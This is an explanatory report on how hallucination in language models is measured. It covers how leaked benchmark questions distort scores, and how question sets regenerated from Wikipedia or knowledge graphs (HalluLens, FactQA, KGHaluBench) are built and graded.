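# Dynamically generated and refreshed question sets for measuring hallucination

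## Hallucination rates and how leaked questions distort them

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of training text. It usually answers a factual question even when that text didn't contain the answer, and its made-up answers read as smoothly as its correct ones. Researchers call these made-up answers hallucinations. They usually measure how often a model hallucinates by asking it many factual questions and counting the wrong answers.

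Test designers mostly publish their fixed lists of questions on the web, and developers gather their training text from the web. A model that has memorized a test during training can repeat the answers without being more reliable on other questions, so its measured hallucination rate is too low. Some designers now write a new set of questions for each evaluation (a regenerated set), or publish a set and replace some or all of its questions on a schedule (a refreshed set). How much this helps depends on what the rate counts and how many questions leak.

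### Two rates from one test

Each question in such a test comes with a gold answer, the answer stored as correct. A judge, nowadays usually a second language model, compares the reply with the gold answer and marks it as correct, wrong or an abstention. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says the model does not know. From these counts come two different hallucination rates:

- hallucination rate per question = wrong answers ÷ all questions asked, including those the model declined
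- hallucination rate per attempt = wrong answers ÷ questions the model tried to answer

If a model declines 200 of 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and gets 200 wrong, its hallucination rate is 20% per question (200/1,000) and 25% per attempt (200/800).

That looks like a small difference, but models vary enormously in how readily they abstain. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, put 5,000 short questions, freshly written from Wikipedia pages, to thirteen models. They reported the rate per attempt together with the share of abstentions, and the rate per question follows by arithmetic. Three of their models, all from 2024 and long since superseded, show what can happen:

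| Model | Abstentions | Rate per attempt | Rate per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

The smallest model has the lowest hallucination rate of the three per question, because it declined to answer five questions in six, but the highest rate per attempt. A hallucination rate is close to meaningless without its denominator, and readers will also want to see the number of abstentions.

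Now suppose some of the 1,000 questions leak into the first model's training data, and as a result 100 of its 200 wrong replies become correct. The rate per question falls to 10% and the rate per attempt to 12.5%. Both rates have halved, although the model is as unreliable as before on questions outside the test.

Leaked answers can also turn abstentions into correct replies, which lowers the rate per attempt but not the rate per question. If 100 of the 200 abstentions become correct replies and the 200 errors remain, the rate per question stays at 20%, while the rate per attempt drops from 25% to 22.2% because there are now 900 attempts instead of 800.

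### Hallucination and factual error

So far, this report has treated any wrong answer as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues think this conflates hallucinations with factual errors. They define a factual error as a reply that is inconsistent with the world, and a hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data (extrinsic hallucination) or with the text the user supplied (intrinsic hallucination).

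One example is a model with a knowledge cutoff of September 2023, meaning that its training data contains little or nothing from after that date. When asked for the date of the latest Summer Olympics, the model names the Tokyo Games of July and August 2021. That reply was false as of December 2024, since Paris had hosted the Games by then. But it agrees with everything in the training data, so Bang and colleagues class it as a factual error and not a hallucination. A true reply can also be a hallucination if it contradicts the input, as when a user pastes in a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, asks where they took place according to that document, and gets the reply "Paris".

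This usage is contested, and may be a minority one. Two much-cited surveys from 2023, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, count conflicts with real-world facts as a type of hallucination. The argument for separating hallucination from lack of knowledge is mostly practical. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while a search tool adds the knowledge needed to correct outdated answers. A developer who sees only a combined number cannot tell which problem to work on.

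Outsiders rarely get to see a model's training data, so they usually can't check replies against it directly. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. It is a decent but incomplete substitute. When human annotators checked claims from the models' longer answers, they could neither confirm nor refute 5% of them using Wikipedia.

The choice between the two definitions makes little practical difference for a stable fact with an encyclopaedia page. A wrong answer about the length of a river conflicts with the world and, almost certainly, with the training data. The definitions classify answers differently when the fact has changed since the cutoff, or when the training data often repeats a popular falsehood.

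### The evidence for leaks

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. One way to estimate how often it occurs is to search the kind of text that developers train on. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for the questions of 24 well-known tests. They split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the text.

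Of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, 10.8% were dirty in a collection that ends in 2020 and 30.2% in a web crawl from early 2025. Depending on the collection, between 58% and 83% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the test's own format. This can happen without anyone cheating. Some tests took their questions from the web, quiz sites copy questions from tests, and research papers that print test questions as examples later become training text.

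Newer tests start with no leaked questions but gradually accumulate them. The leaked share of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from zero in the older collections to 2% in one of the 2025 crawls. The search finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded copies. A question's presence in a web crawl also doesn't show that any particular model has seen it.

#### A twin for TruthfulQA

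Measuring how publication affects a test's scores requires a second test that is unseen but otherwise equivalent. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote one by hand for TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues published in 2022 to see whether models repeat popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens if you wake a sleepwalker. The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, mirrors TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category. It covers only the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered for difficulty against an early version of GPT-3, because that version is no longer available to repeat the filtering.

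For each new entry, the writers drew an original at random and wrote one on a similar topic with similar sentence structure. Their guide even recommends that the new set contain the same sorts of mistakes as the old one. They used no language model at any stage, to keep a model's habits out of the questions.

They then ran four tests of whether the two sets could have come from the same source. The twin set would have failed if any test had found a difference at the 5% significance level.

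The first test compared difficulty. Three older models with training data from before TruthfulQA's release should do equally well on TruthfulQA and its twin, and their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points, all within the margin of error. In the second, the team trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the sets apart. Its accuracy was 53.7%, against 50% for random guessing. In the third, 23 participants saw labelled examples from both sets and then tried to pick the one new entry out of three. They succeeded 31.3% of the time, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing. In the fourth, the team turned each entry into a vector that represents its meaning, measured how similar the entries within each set were, and compared the result with random reshufflings of the two sets. The twin passed, but the p-value for the original set was 6.7%, give or take 1.9, which is uncomfortably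 close to the threshold.

Passing such tests means that nobody found a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. For two of the three older models, the margin of error for difficulty was 7 or 8 points. These models are also weak, and a weak model may do equally badly on two sets that a strong one would find unequal. Haimes and colleagues raise this concern and tried to address it by giving the old models worked examples and more than one guess. Still, the tests are harder to pass than they seem. When Haimes and colleagues ran them on the 50 public questions of GSM1k, a newly written companion to the arithmetic test GSM8K, BERT could tell the old questions from the new.

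They then ran twenty models, current at the time, on both versions. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the unseen twin. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points on the twin, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. Every reply was a choice from a list of options, so the public questions understated GPT-3.5's error rate by the same 13.1 points. These models are now old and their scores don't measure present ones, but they show how much publishing the questions can distort results.

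Verbatim contamination may not explain the whole gap. A developer who tunes a model towards a famous test, without ever training on its questions, would also produce a gap, and Haimes and colleagues do not try to separate the two. They cite an earlier experiment by Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong option of a TruthfulQA question and asked models to fill it in. ChatGPT reproduced the exact missing text 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%. It is hard to see how a model could do that without prior exposure to the questions. Oddly, the models with higher rates had smaller score gaps, although three models are too few to support a conclusion.

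#### Faults that have nothing to do with leaks

TruthfulQA has other problems that affect how to read its scores. Bang and colleagues audited it by running Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct with the most common scoring method and reading the cases marked wrong. This method computes how probable the model finds each answer option and takes the most probable as the model's choice, instead of scoring a written reply. More than 200 of the items marked wrong, about a quarter of the whole test, could have been factually correct. One likely cause is that an option phrased in the model's preferred tone gets a high probability whether or not it is true.

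Some of TruthfulQA's gold answers are also faulty. One is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, which published studies dispute. Another is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. This was out of date for a time, because Thailand decriminalised cannabis after TruthfulQA came out and later reversed course. The question also doesn't mention recreational use. For some questions, a stored correct answer is effectively a refusal, such as "I have no comment", and a model that gives real information is marked wrong.

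Bang and colleagues also describe TruthfulQA as saturated because it has entered training data, but they cite Deng and colleagues for this, and their own audit does not test it. The audit does establish that errors in a fixed test raise the measured hallucination rate while leaks lower it, and that the two effects can partly cancel. A model that has memorised the answer key is also marked correct when it repeats the key's mistakes.

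If hallucination is defined as output inconsistent with the training data, most of the errors TruthfulQA detects are not hallucinations, because a model that repeats a misconception common in its training data is consistent with that data.

#### Base models that recite the test

The most graphic evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), which studied base models. These models have been through the main phase of training on raw text but have not been trained further as assistants. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples followed by a question, and cut it off once it has answered. Qin and colleagues removed the cut-off. A base model will normally then carry on in the same format and make up more questions and answers. In some cases, however, the models produced other questions from the same test, which appeared nowhere in the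 input.

The rule for counting a leak was strict. The model had to write out the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the gold answer, word for word apart from capitals and spacing. Paraphrases did not count, nor did a program that did the same job as the stored solution in different code. The team ran four base models on 20 tests. A selection of the results, as the share of each test that the model reproduced:

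| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, short answers) | 0.3% | <0.1% | 0.3% | <0.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| HumanEval+ (the same problems) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

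In one run, Baidu's ERNIE model answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote out fifteen more in the same order as the test file. Fourteen of them matched the file completely. On HumanEval, the model reproduced a typo from the original.

To measure how much the leaks raised the scores, Qin and colleagues recalculated them with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Its OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2. The 14.2 is a lower bound, not an estimate of the model's ability, because it assumes that ERNIE would have missed every leaked question had it never seen them. The other three models had no detected leaks on OpenBookQA and scored between 88 and 96.

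A high score in this probe is usually hard to explain without leakage, but WinoGrande is the exception. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model can construct one from the other, which is why all four models score about the same there.

A low strict figure is much weaker evidence than a high one, as the HumanEval rows show. ERNIE's strict figure drops from 96.3% on HumanEval to 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses the same problems with somewhat different stored solutions. ERNIE still recites 98.8% of the questions, so the drop comes only from the lost match with the stored solutions. Someone who saw only the strict figure for HumanEval+ would have concluded that the test had barely leaked.

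The strictness of the rule cannot explain the low figures for TriviaQA, which stay at or below 0.3% even when only the question has to match. So none of the four models recites TriviaQA wholesale in the way that ERNIE recites OpenBookQA. But the method is suited to catching a test that the model has learned as one continuous run of text. If a few hundred TriviaQA questions had reached the training data one at a time, each on a different quiz page, a prompt about some other question would not lead the model to them. Yet the model might answer every one of them from memory when asked. Qin and colleagues caution that zero matches do not establish that the training data is clean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that most detection methods can miss contamination.

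This matters because TriviaQA is the closest thing to a hallucination test among the 20. It asks for short factual answers, with no options to choose from and no text to read. The dramatic numbers all belong to multiple-choice science, arithmetic and code. That test questions leak on a large scale is by now beyond reasonable doubt, and Retro-Misconceptions makes a good case that publication can shift a truthfulness score by ten points or more. Direct proof that leaks have lowered a particular published hallucination rate is harder to come by. The argument for fresh questions rests partly on that gap in the evidence, since a designer who cannot rule out leaks would do better not to depend on their absence. (New questions do not stop every kind of leak either.)

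### Two kinds of freshness

A fresh question may be a new question about an old fact or a question about a new fact.

One of the sample questions from Bang and colleagues is about who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The wording may be minutes old, but the event is in every history of the Korean War, and any large model will have encountered it many times in training. This does not compromise the test, because the test is meant to measure whether the model knows such facts. The questions are a small sample from a huge population of facts that somebody might ask about, and the error rate on the sample is useful only as an estimate of the error rate on the population. Learning history from ordinary books and web pages lowers both rates, whereas learning the test's own questions lowers only the rate on the sample and makes the estimate too low.

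Questions about post-cutoff facts, which became true or public after the model's knowledge cutoff, are almost impossible to leak because they could not have existed when the training data closed. But the training data could not have contained the answers either. The only honest reply from a model without a search tool is to abstain, because any answer would be out of date or a guess. Bang and colleagues conclude that tests built on current events, such as FreshQA and RealTimeQA, cannot serve as hallucination tests, since an error from outdated knowledge is not a hallucination.

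That seems right for the Tokyo answer, but less clearly right for a model that invents a result for an election held after its cutoff, since nothing in its training data supports the reply. Bang and colleagues elsewhere list questions that need up-to-date knowledge among those that can lead a model to fabricate, so their account appears to allow both verdicts. A wrong answer to a post-cutoff question can therefore be stale or invented, and a plain count of wrong answers does not distinguish the two.

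Whether a question asks about a new or an old fact also depends on the model's training cutoff. The host of the 2024 Olympics was a new fact for a model with a September 2023 cutoff but is an old one for a model with a 2025 cutoff, and by then the question itself may have been on the web for a year.

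## Generating questions from encyclopaedia pages

Writing new questions about old facts requires a large store of facts that the models have probably read and an easy way to turn them into questions. An encyclopaedia can supply the facts, and a language model (the generator) can write the questions. HalluLens, a test suite by Bang and colleagues, works this way. Its short-answer task, PreciseWikiQA, generates 5,000 new questions at the start of each evaluation instead of using a permanent list.

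### From page to graded reply

A program draws 5,000 pages at random from GoodWiki, a 2023 collection of 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality, taking 500 from each of ten difficulty levels. A short question needs only one fact, so the program splits the page into sections and picks one at random. For example, from a page about the Korean War, it might pick the section on General Douglas MacArthur's dismissal, which could lead to the question of who relieved him in April 1951.

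The generator reads that section and writes a question. The question must be objective and answerable from the section alone, and its answer must be a single word or phrase. It also has to make sense to somebody who has never seen the section, so it names the general and the month. Only a reader with the page open would understand "Who relieved him?"

In a separate step, the generator takes the question and the section and writes the gold answer, which here would be Matthew Ridgway. Bang and colleagues separate the two steps to get better questions. If the section turns out at this step not to answer the question, the generator has to write another one. The program also discards any question whose answer is longer than ten words. In a sample that the team checked, about 97% of the gold answers were right.

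The model under test then receives only the question. A judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, grades the reply in two passes. It first checks whether the model abstained. A reply that disputes the question does not count as an abstention, because the designers assume every question is valid. If the model attempted an answer, the judge compares it with the gold answer and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two count as wrong. For example, "Ridgway" should count as correct, while "Omar Bradley" or a reply too vague to check should count as wrong.

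The judge was right about 96% of the time in both passes. However, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the prompt for the second pass asks for one of three labels but also tells the judge to reply yes or no.

### What depends on Wikipedia being in the training data

Bang and colleagues assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia, so they can treat a wrong answer as a fault in the model rather than a gap in its training data. They can also treat abstentions as faults, which they call "false refusals", because a model trained on the page should be able to answer.

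PreciseWikiQA is meant to catch errors about material the model saw in training. The model may not have seen a passage if its developer left Wikipedia out of the training data, or if editors added the passage after the model's knowledge cutoff. Abstaining is then the best reply, and a score that treats it as a fault penalises the better-behaved model. Hallucination rates are less affected, since an invented name has no support in the training data whether or not the page was included. But when pages are missing, those rates also include errors that come from not knowing the material.

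Wikipedia pages also change, and GoodWiki's gold answers come from 2023 versions. A model from 2026 may have been trained on a later version with a corrected figure or a new record holder, and the judge would mark its newer answer wrong. This could happen with a question about how many goals a footballer has scored, but not with one about MacArthur's dismissal. Each run generates new questions from the same ageing passages, so the problem should grow until somebody replaces the collection.

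Even if a model was trained on a page, it may not have retained the contents. A model with eight billion parameters is unlikely to retain every detail of 44,754 pages, and there seems to be little reason to want it to answer questions about details it has not retained. The share of questions a model declines to answer is probably better treated as a description of its behaviour than as an error rate.

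### The 2024 results and later runs

The table below extends the earlier comparison to all thirteen superseded models that Bang and colleagues tested, ordered by their rate per question.

| Model | Abstentions | Wrong per attempt | Wrong per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 37.3% | 17.9% | 30.1% |
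| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 51.3% | 18.7% | 17.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 50.2% | 40.1% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 19.2% | 68.3% | 55.2% | 25.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 76.0% | 58.6% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9% | 78.1% | 65.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 85.2% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% | 24.2% |
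| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 74.9% | 17.3% |

GPT-4o declined 4.13% of the questions and got 45.15% of the rest wrong, so it got about 43% of all questions wrong (0.9587 × 45.15%). Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.77% and got 26.84% of the rest wrong, or about 12% of all questions (0.4323 × 26.84%). GPT-4o's error rate is therefore 1.7 times Llama's on attempted questions but 3.7 times Llama's on all questions. GPT-4o also gave far more correct answers. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the two models tie when a wrong answer loses about two thirds of a point, and Llama scores higher when the penalty is larger.

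Llama-3.3 70B had an abstention rate 32 percentage points lower than Llama-3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size. Its share of correct answers was 10 points higher and its share of wrong answers was 22 points higher, so wrong answers made up more than two thirds of the net increase in attempts.

According to *Lost in Diffusion* (2026), the original HalluLens used Llama-3.1 models both to write the questions and to grade the replies. The model with the lowest rate per attempt came from the same family, which makes the Llama-3.1 scores harder to trust. The overlap may not have helped the model, but the scores alone can't show whether it did.

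The method is still in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), published in October, reports HalluLens results for new checkpoints in a family of openly released models. Across four sets of PreciseWikiQA results, the checkpoints answered between 54.0% and 71.9% of all questions wrongly and abstained on between 9.4% and 18.7%. Excluding abstentions, between 66% and 82% of answers were wrong. These checkpoints are not in the table with Gemma and Qwen because the judge was a different model, Qwen3.5-27B, and the paper warns against comparing its scores with the original ones. Using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge instead changed the rates by at most two points, which suggests that the choice between these two judges has little effect.

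*Lost in Diffusion* also replaced the generator. It used Gemini-2.5-Flash to write 5,000 new questions and grade the replies of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The procedure is otherwise the same, but a different generator may choose different facts from the same section, so the resulting questions may differ in difficulty.

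### Paragraph-length answers

People often ask a chatbot for an explanation rather than a single name, and an explanation can be partly right. LongWiki, the second HalluLens task, extends the method to such answers. The generator reads a section and writes a request that needs at least a paragraph to answer, such as describing the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. To check the length, it also writes a mock answer from the section, and the program discards the request if this answer has fewer than four sentences. The mock answer has no other use. An evaluation uses 250 requests, all from the five easier levels, because models would decline too many requests about obscure pages and leave little to grade.

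There is no single gold answer to compare a paragraph with, so the grading works claim by claim. After checking for abstention, it has three steps:

1. **Claim extraction.** Llama-3.1-405B breaks each sentence into claims that can be true or false by themselves. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan, which yields three claims: that it has a chrysanthemum design, that the background is white and that the flag is square. (The sentence also calls the design smaller than on a similar flag, and this detail is missing from the list.)
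2. **Evidence retrieval.** A program gathers the page behind the request and other Wikipedia pages whose titles contain a name from it. It cuts them into passages of 256 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and keeps the five passages closest in meaning to the claim.
3. **Verification.** Llama-3.1-405B decides whether the passages support the claim.

Bang and colleagues deliberately left web search out of the program because they want to know whether an answer agrees with something like the training data, and the web shows what is true today.

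The scores for one reply are then:

- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply
- recall at 32 = supported claims ÷ 32, capped at 100%
- F1 at 32 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The combined score includes recall because a model could otherwise get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. But this can give a higher score to a reply with more unsupported claims. For example, a reply with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, could have a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 62%. A longer reply to the same question with 48 claims, 30 of them supported, would have a precision of 62.5%, a recall of 94% and an F1 of 75%. The second reply scores higher even though it has 18 unsupported claims and the first has 4. Precision is therefore the relevant measure for hallucination, and 100% minus precision is the nearest equivalent to the rate per attempt.

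By that measure, GPT-4o hallucinated less than Llama-3.1-405B, the reverse of their order on short questions. GPT-4o's precision was 71.0%, so 29% of its claims lacked support, against 43% for Llama (precision 56.9%). Llama had a low rate on short questions but also declined to answer many of them, whereas it declined only 8.9% of the LongWiki requests. A model writing a paragraph can also choose which facts to mention, while a short question asks for one particular fact. Either difference could explain the reversal, and the results don't separate their effects.

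A true claim is still marked unsupported if none of the five passages mentions it. The scores also depend on how finely the judge divides the text. A judge that split the flag sentence into four supported claims instead of three would raise the recall even if the reply stayed the same. This matters in practice because other teams do replace the judge. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for both extraction and verification.

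HalluLens's third task, NonExistentRefusal, measures how often models asked about invented things, such as animals, medicines and shops, describe them as if they existed.

### FactQA, a set replaced from time to time

The Qatar Computing Research Institute runs a public testing platform called aiXamine. When Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues described it in *aiXamine* (2026), the platform tested for hallucination with seven fixed sets, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. FactQA is a refreshed set for the same platform. Its questions also come from Wikipedia, but they pass through a longer series of filters, which Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil describe in *SSP-Bench* (2026).

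The generator starts from 24 broad topics and proposes narrower subjects, such as Nobel Prize winners in physics, skipping any it used in earlier rounds. A program then fetches random Wikipedia pages on each subject. The generator writes three questions and their answers from one paragraph in a single step, whereas PreciseWikiQA uses two steps. The prompt requires questions that an expert could answer without the paragraph and that don't give away the answer.

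The program then filters the question-answer pairs. It runs simple checks of form, and a language model scores the quality of each question. A tool called RAGAS estimates whether each answer follows from the passage and addresses the question, and the program drops pairs that score too low. It keeps the passage so that people can check disputed answers later. Several models then answer the remaining questions, and their results give each question a difficulty score and a measure of how well it distinguishes between models.

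FactQA also has a novelty score, which PreciseWikiQA lacks. A program measures how much each question differs in meaning from the nearest question in existing public tests. A reworded TriviaQA question would be close in meaning to the original and score badly, even if a search for matching text found nothing.

Finally, a program adds up the weighted scores and picks questions one at a time, avoiding any that are too similar to those already chosen. In the run that Deniz and colleagues report, eight rounds of writing produced 2,708 candidates, and 1,281 made the final set. Novelty is only one of the scores, and the largest weight goes to how well a question distinguishes between models. A question that closely resembles a public one can therefore still be chosen if its other scores are high.

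aiXamine defines the FactQA score as the share of replies that are either correct or admit to not knowing. That is 100% minus the hallucination rate per question, so a model that always abstained would get full marks. This made little difference to the 24 models that Deniz and colleagues tested, which declined only 2.3% of the questions on average. The best of the models, accessed in March and April 2026, was GPT-5 mini (listed simply as GPT-5), with 7.1% wrong per question. The worst was Gemma-3-1B with 53.6%.

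GPT-4o answered 9.0% of questions wrongly on FactQA and 43.3% on PreciseWikiQA. Llama-3.3-70B answered 9.3% and 40.1% wrongly. Both tests use newly written questions from Wikipedia, but the error rates on PreciseWikiQA are more than four times as high, probably mainly because of the choice of facts. PreciseWikiQA deliberately includes obscure pages and picks a section at random, so one of its sample questions is about a film's rank in a survey of critics. FactQA starts from broad topics and steers the generator away from details that only a reader of the paragraph would know. Differences between the tests' question generators and judges may also contribute. A hallucination rate from generated questions means little to a reader who doesn't know how the designers chose the facts.

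The models' ranking is more stable than their hallucination rates. Deniz and colleagues compared their ranking with those from fixed tests using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.70 for SimpleQA (another set of short factual questions), 0.65 for TriviaQA and only 0.29 for TruthfulQA. The agreement with SimpleQA and TriviaQA would be surprising if leaks had greatly changed the order of models on those tests. But leaks that helped every model equally would lower all the rates without changing the order, so the comparison doesn't rule out leaks in the fixed tests.

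### A new set every time or a new edition now and then

PreciseWikiQA is regenerated for each evaluation, whereas every FactQA evaluation uses the latest published edition. Regenerating guards against leaks because a question that did not exist until the evaluation began cannot have been in the training data, except by coincidence. A published edition can leak from the day it appears, so its protection depends on how soon the next one replaces it. aiXamine says only that FactQA is updated "periodically".

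The supply of new questions is limited, however. Each run of PreciseWikiQA uses 5,000 of 44,754 pages, or about one in nine, so two independent runs will share about 560 pages on average, and more if the difficulty levels differ in size. Few questions should recur exactly, because the program may pick a different section of a shared page and the generator may pick a different fact.

Published editions are better for comparing models because all models tested on one edition answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set affects them all. If two models with error rates near 9% each answered a different set of 1,281 questions, chance alone could separate their scores by about 2.2 points in either direction (the 95% range). That is as large as the gap between the first and tenth models in the FactQA results. A team that regenerates questions can avoid this problem by testing all its models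 together on one new set, but it can't do so for a model that another laboratory has already tested. Averaging scores over several runs also helps, and PreciseWikiQA's scores varied little over three runs.

Publishing the questions also lets outsiders inspect them, report wrong gold answers and repeat an old evaluation. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that regenerating questions makes results harder to reproduce, which is partly why they released their code and used openly available models. Another team can rerun the procedure, but it will get different questions. It can use the original questions only if someone saved them, and once they are on the web, they are a fixed test like any other.

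Both methods also require many model calls. PreciseWikiQA needs at least 10,000 calls to the generator, one for each question and one for each answer, before any model is tested. FactQA has a panel of models answer every candidate question, including the half that is later discarded. This much computation is reasonable if the questions will be used in many evaluations, but hard to justify for just one.

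The two approaches overlap in practice. A team can generate one PreciseWikiQA set and use it for months. *GRAD* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, used 100 PreciseWikiQA questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. This is acceptable, but questions used for training are no longer fresh for the resulting system. A platform with published editions has the opposite problem, because a ranking that lists last year's models beside new ones mixes results from different editions unless someone reruns the old models.

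## Generating questions from knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Hawaii), so a question generator doesn't have to find the fact in a paragraph, as it would with an encyclopaedia page. A program can leave out the object, ask for it and keep it as the gold answer. This makes questions very easy to produce, although it takes some care to get one with a single right answer.

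### From triple to question

The simplest tool is a template, a sentence with gaps for the subject and the object. For a test called GraphEval, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a template for every relation in DBpedia, a graph drawn from Wikipedia, and then revised the templates by hand (*Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs*). A person can read every template because DBpedia's 16.9 million triples use only 633 relations.

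A mistake in a template carries over to every statement made from it. The template for "starring", a relation with about 541,000 triples, describes the subject as "a character in a movie or play" and uses the object as the title of that movie or play. In DBpedia the subject of this relation is normally the film and the object is the actor, so the program would generate the statement that *Die Hard* is a character in a movie or play called Bruce Willis.

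A language model can instead word each triple separately. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tried both methods on the same triples and found that the form of the question mattered more than whether a template or a model had worded it. When ChatGPT had to fill a blank in a sentence, 5.1% of its attempts were right with templates and 2.5% with sentences by GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 wrote questions beginning with words like "who" or "where", 19.6% of ChatGPT's attempts were right. Models often responded to the blanks by repeating the placeholder. These models are long obsolete, but changing the form of the question changed ChatGPT's hallucination rate per attempt by some 15 points.

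A generator can also change the fact it is given. *OMNIA* (2026), a paper about filling gaps in knowledge graphs, describes a trial with 500 candidate triples that were not necessarily true. When given a one-line instruction to turn each triple into a sentence, the model altered the meaning of 38. When explicitly told to leave false triples false, it altered none. If a test needs false statements, a generator that corrects them makes the answer key wrong.

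### Several right answers and shared names

If a graph lists three employers for a chemist, the question "Who employed her?" has three right answers, and a program that stored only one would count the other two as hallucinations. Adding a date usually fixes this, since "Who employed her in 1998?" has one answer if she held one job at a time. The graph must then record when each job began and ended.

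Names can also be ambiguous. "Waterloo", for example, could be the city in Ontario or the one in Iowa, as Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *KGLens*. Their generator adds an alias to each name, which works well for Waterloo but also produces questions about "Tonga (also known as TO)". For relations with several objects, such as the universities Obama attended, they ask the model to list every object. If an entity has ten or more outgoing links, they switch to yes/no questions, because a full list could run to hundreds of names.

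Filtering reduces the number of ambiguous questions but does not eliminate them. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports that 14% of the test questions in GTSQA, a question set built from Wikidata, have more than one answer in the graph, even after selection for unambiguous questions.

### How KGHaluBench builds and grades a question

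Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, designed a regenerated set specifically to measure hallucination. They use Wikidata, a graph that volunteers edit, which held about 118 million entities (people, places, companies, paintings and so on) in August 2025. A program builds each question in four steps:

1. It draws a random batch of entities, discards those whose type is not on an approved list, and puts the rarer types first. Otherwise humans would crowd out paintings.
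2. It collects the facts linked to the chosen entity and removes relations that make poor questions, such as images, given names and official websites.
3. It picks three of the remaining facts at random. If there are fewer than three, it moves on to the next entity.
4. It requests an overview of about 200 words that includes all three facts.

One sample request is for an overview of Robin Williams (1951–2014) that covers his occupation, place of birth and children. The years distinguish him from other people with the same name. For entities other than people, the program adds the entity's type instead. Under a standing instruction, the model must say that it cannot answer if it does not know the entity well enough.

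The years identify which Robin Williams the question is about, but the question doesn't specify how many of his children a reply has to name. He had three, and Robertson and colleagues do not explain how the program grades a reply that names only one.

The first grading step checks whether a reply describes the right entity. A small language model identifies abstentions, and a program compares every other reply with the entity's Wikipedia description. The similarity score is weighted 70% on meaning and 30% on shared words. A reply below the threshold counts as an entity-level hallucination, scores zero and isn't graded further. For example, an overview of a footballer called Robin Williams should fail this check.

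The remaining replies go through a fact check. A language model turns each of the three triples into a sentence, such as "Robin Williams was born in Chicago". A small model, trained to recognise whether one text implies another, then checks whether the reply contains that fact. If it doesn't find the fact, Llama-3.1-8B also checks the reply, and a third model resolves any disagreement between the two. Human graders agreed with the entity check in roughly four out of five cases and with the fact check in seven out of eight.

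### Breadth and depth

The two stages yield two hallucination rates, which Robertson and colleagues call breadth and depth of knowledge:

- breadth rate = replies that fail the entity check ÷ (all replies − abstentions)
- depth rate = requested facts that are wrong or missing ÷ (3 × replies that pass the entity check)

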